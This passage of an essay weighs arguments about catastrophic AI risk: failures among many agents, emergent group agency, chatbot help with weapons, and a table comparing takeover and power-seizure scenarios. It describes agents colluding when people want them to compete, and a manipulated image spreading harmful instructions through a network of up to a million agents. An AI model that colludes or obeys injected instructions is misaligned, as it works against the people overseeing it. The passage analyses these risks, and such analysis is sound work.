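They distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals do damage they could all have avoided. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as the pricing programs did.

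Hammond and colleagues illustrated miscoordination with a driving simulation. They trained one model on the American rule of pulling to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule of pulling to the left. Together the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Two agents were enough to cause the failure, even though each followed its own rule correctly and neither had a goal of its own.

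Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating. They see less reason to expect this of conflict, because conflict comes from the owners' different interests. Agents advising two opposing armies might each serve their own country faithfully and still escalate a crisis. A few very fast agents could do this if nobody had time to intervene, so speed and access to weapons would matter more here than the number of copies.

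The number of agents matters more when a fault can spread between them. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which a single manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if every affected agent passes the image to one new agent in each round, the number of affected agents doubles each round and reaches a million after twenty rounds.

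Small errors can also build up. In another of their experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. At first it could answer about 96% of factual questions about the articles correctly, but by the eighth rewrite it could answer fewer than 60%. GPT-3.5 is now very old, so current models would probably preserve more of the facts.

The argument therefore holds even if agents don't choose their own goals. Sometimes it holds even if they don't choose how to pursue them, since programs with fixed rules caused the stock market crash of May 2010. It does depend on agents running unsupervised, because people checking the messages between agents would slow a failure down and might stop it.

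One complication for this verdict is that a group of agents may behave as if it had a goal that none of its members has, which Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency. If this happens, holding every agent's goals fixed does not fix the group's goals, and the group as a whole is choosing ends.

Premise 4 has the least support. Hammond and colleagues deliberately chose examples smaller than the catastrophes other writers describe. Exchanges recovered from the 2010 flash crash within the hour, and engineers can build something like trading halts into other systems. A failure would be harder to contain if most agents in banking, energy and transport ran on the same few models, because the systems needed for recovery might fail too.

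### Help with weapons

Carlini also considers a danger that may need neither autonomy nor scale:

1. Most people who would like to kill very large numbers of others do not know how to.
2. Recruiting experts is risky, because each new person may go to the police.
3. A sufficiently capable model could supply the missing knowledge.
4. One person could then do what used to take a team.

A chatbot could help an attacker cause a catastrophe just by answering questions, and one copy in one conversation might be enough. The argument therefore depends on the model's capability and doesn't require autonomy. In March 2025, Carlini cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the models it tested gave would-be attackers no more help than the internet did. Models have improved so much since then that this finding is weak evidence about current ones.

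Knowledge may never have been the main obstacle. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, none of which a chatbot can provide. If these are the main barriers, the argument is weak at any level of autonomy. But agents could then help in ways that chatbots can't, because an agent might order supplies, operate laboratory equipment remotely and correct a beginner's mistakes over several weeks. In that case, an agent's choice of means and its access would matter as well as its capability.

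Scale matters in one respect, which is that a model with more users is likely to have more dangerous ones. If a billion people use a model and one in a hundred million of them wants to build a weapon that could cause a catastrophe, that is ten people. But limiting how much each person can use the model would do little good, since a single success could be catastrophic. Reliable refusals and controls on dangerous materials would help more.

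### The six arguments compared

The verdicts in this table assume that agents pursue only goals that people set, by means those people would accept.

| Argument | Sense of autonomy needed | Scale needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI with its own aims | Choice of ends, or almost unlimited choice of means | Very many copies, unless one system is far more capable than people or can copy itself | Fails |
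| Seizure of power by a few people | Running unsupervised and choice of means | Enough agents to replace soldiers and officials | Survives, and obedience makes it worse |
| Mass surveillance and total enforcement | Running unsupervised | Very large, at very low cost | Survives, but becomes a catastrophe only with people or machines to enforce it |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Running unsupervised and choice of means | Enough agents to replace most human work | Survives for most people, less clearly for the owners of AI |
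| Failures among many agents | Running unsupervised, sometimes choice of means | At least two agents, with greater danger from speed, numbers and shared models | Survives, with little evidence of harm on a catastrophic scale |
| Help with weapons | None | One copy | Survives, and depends on capability |
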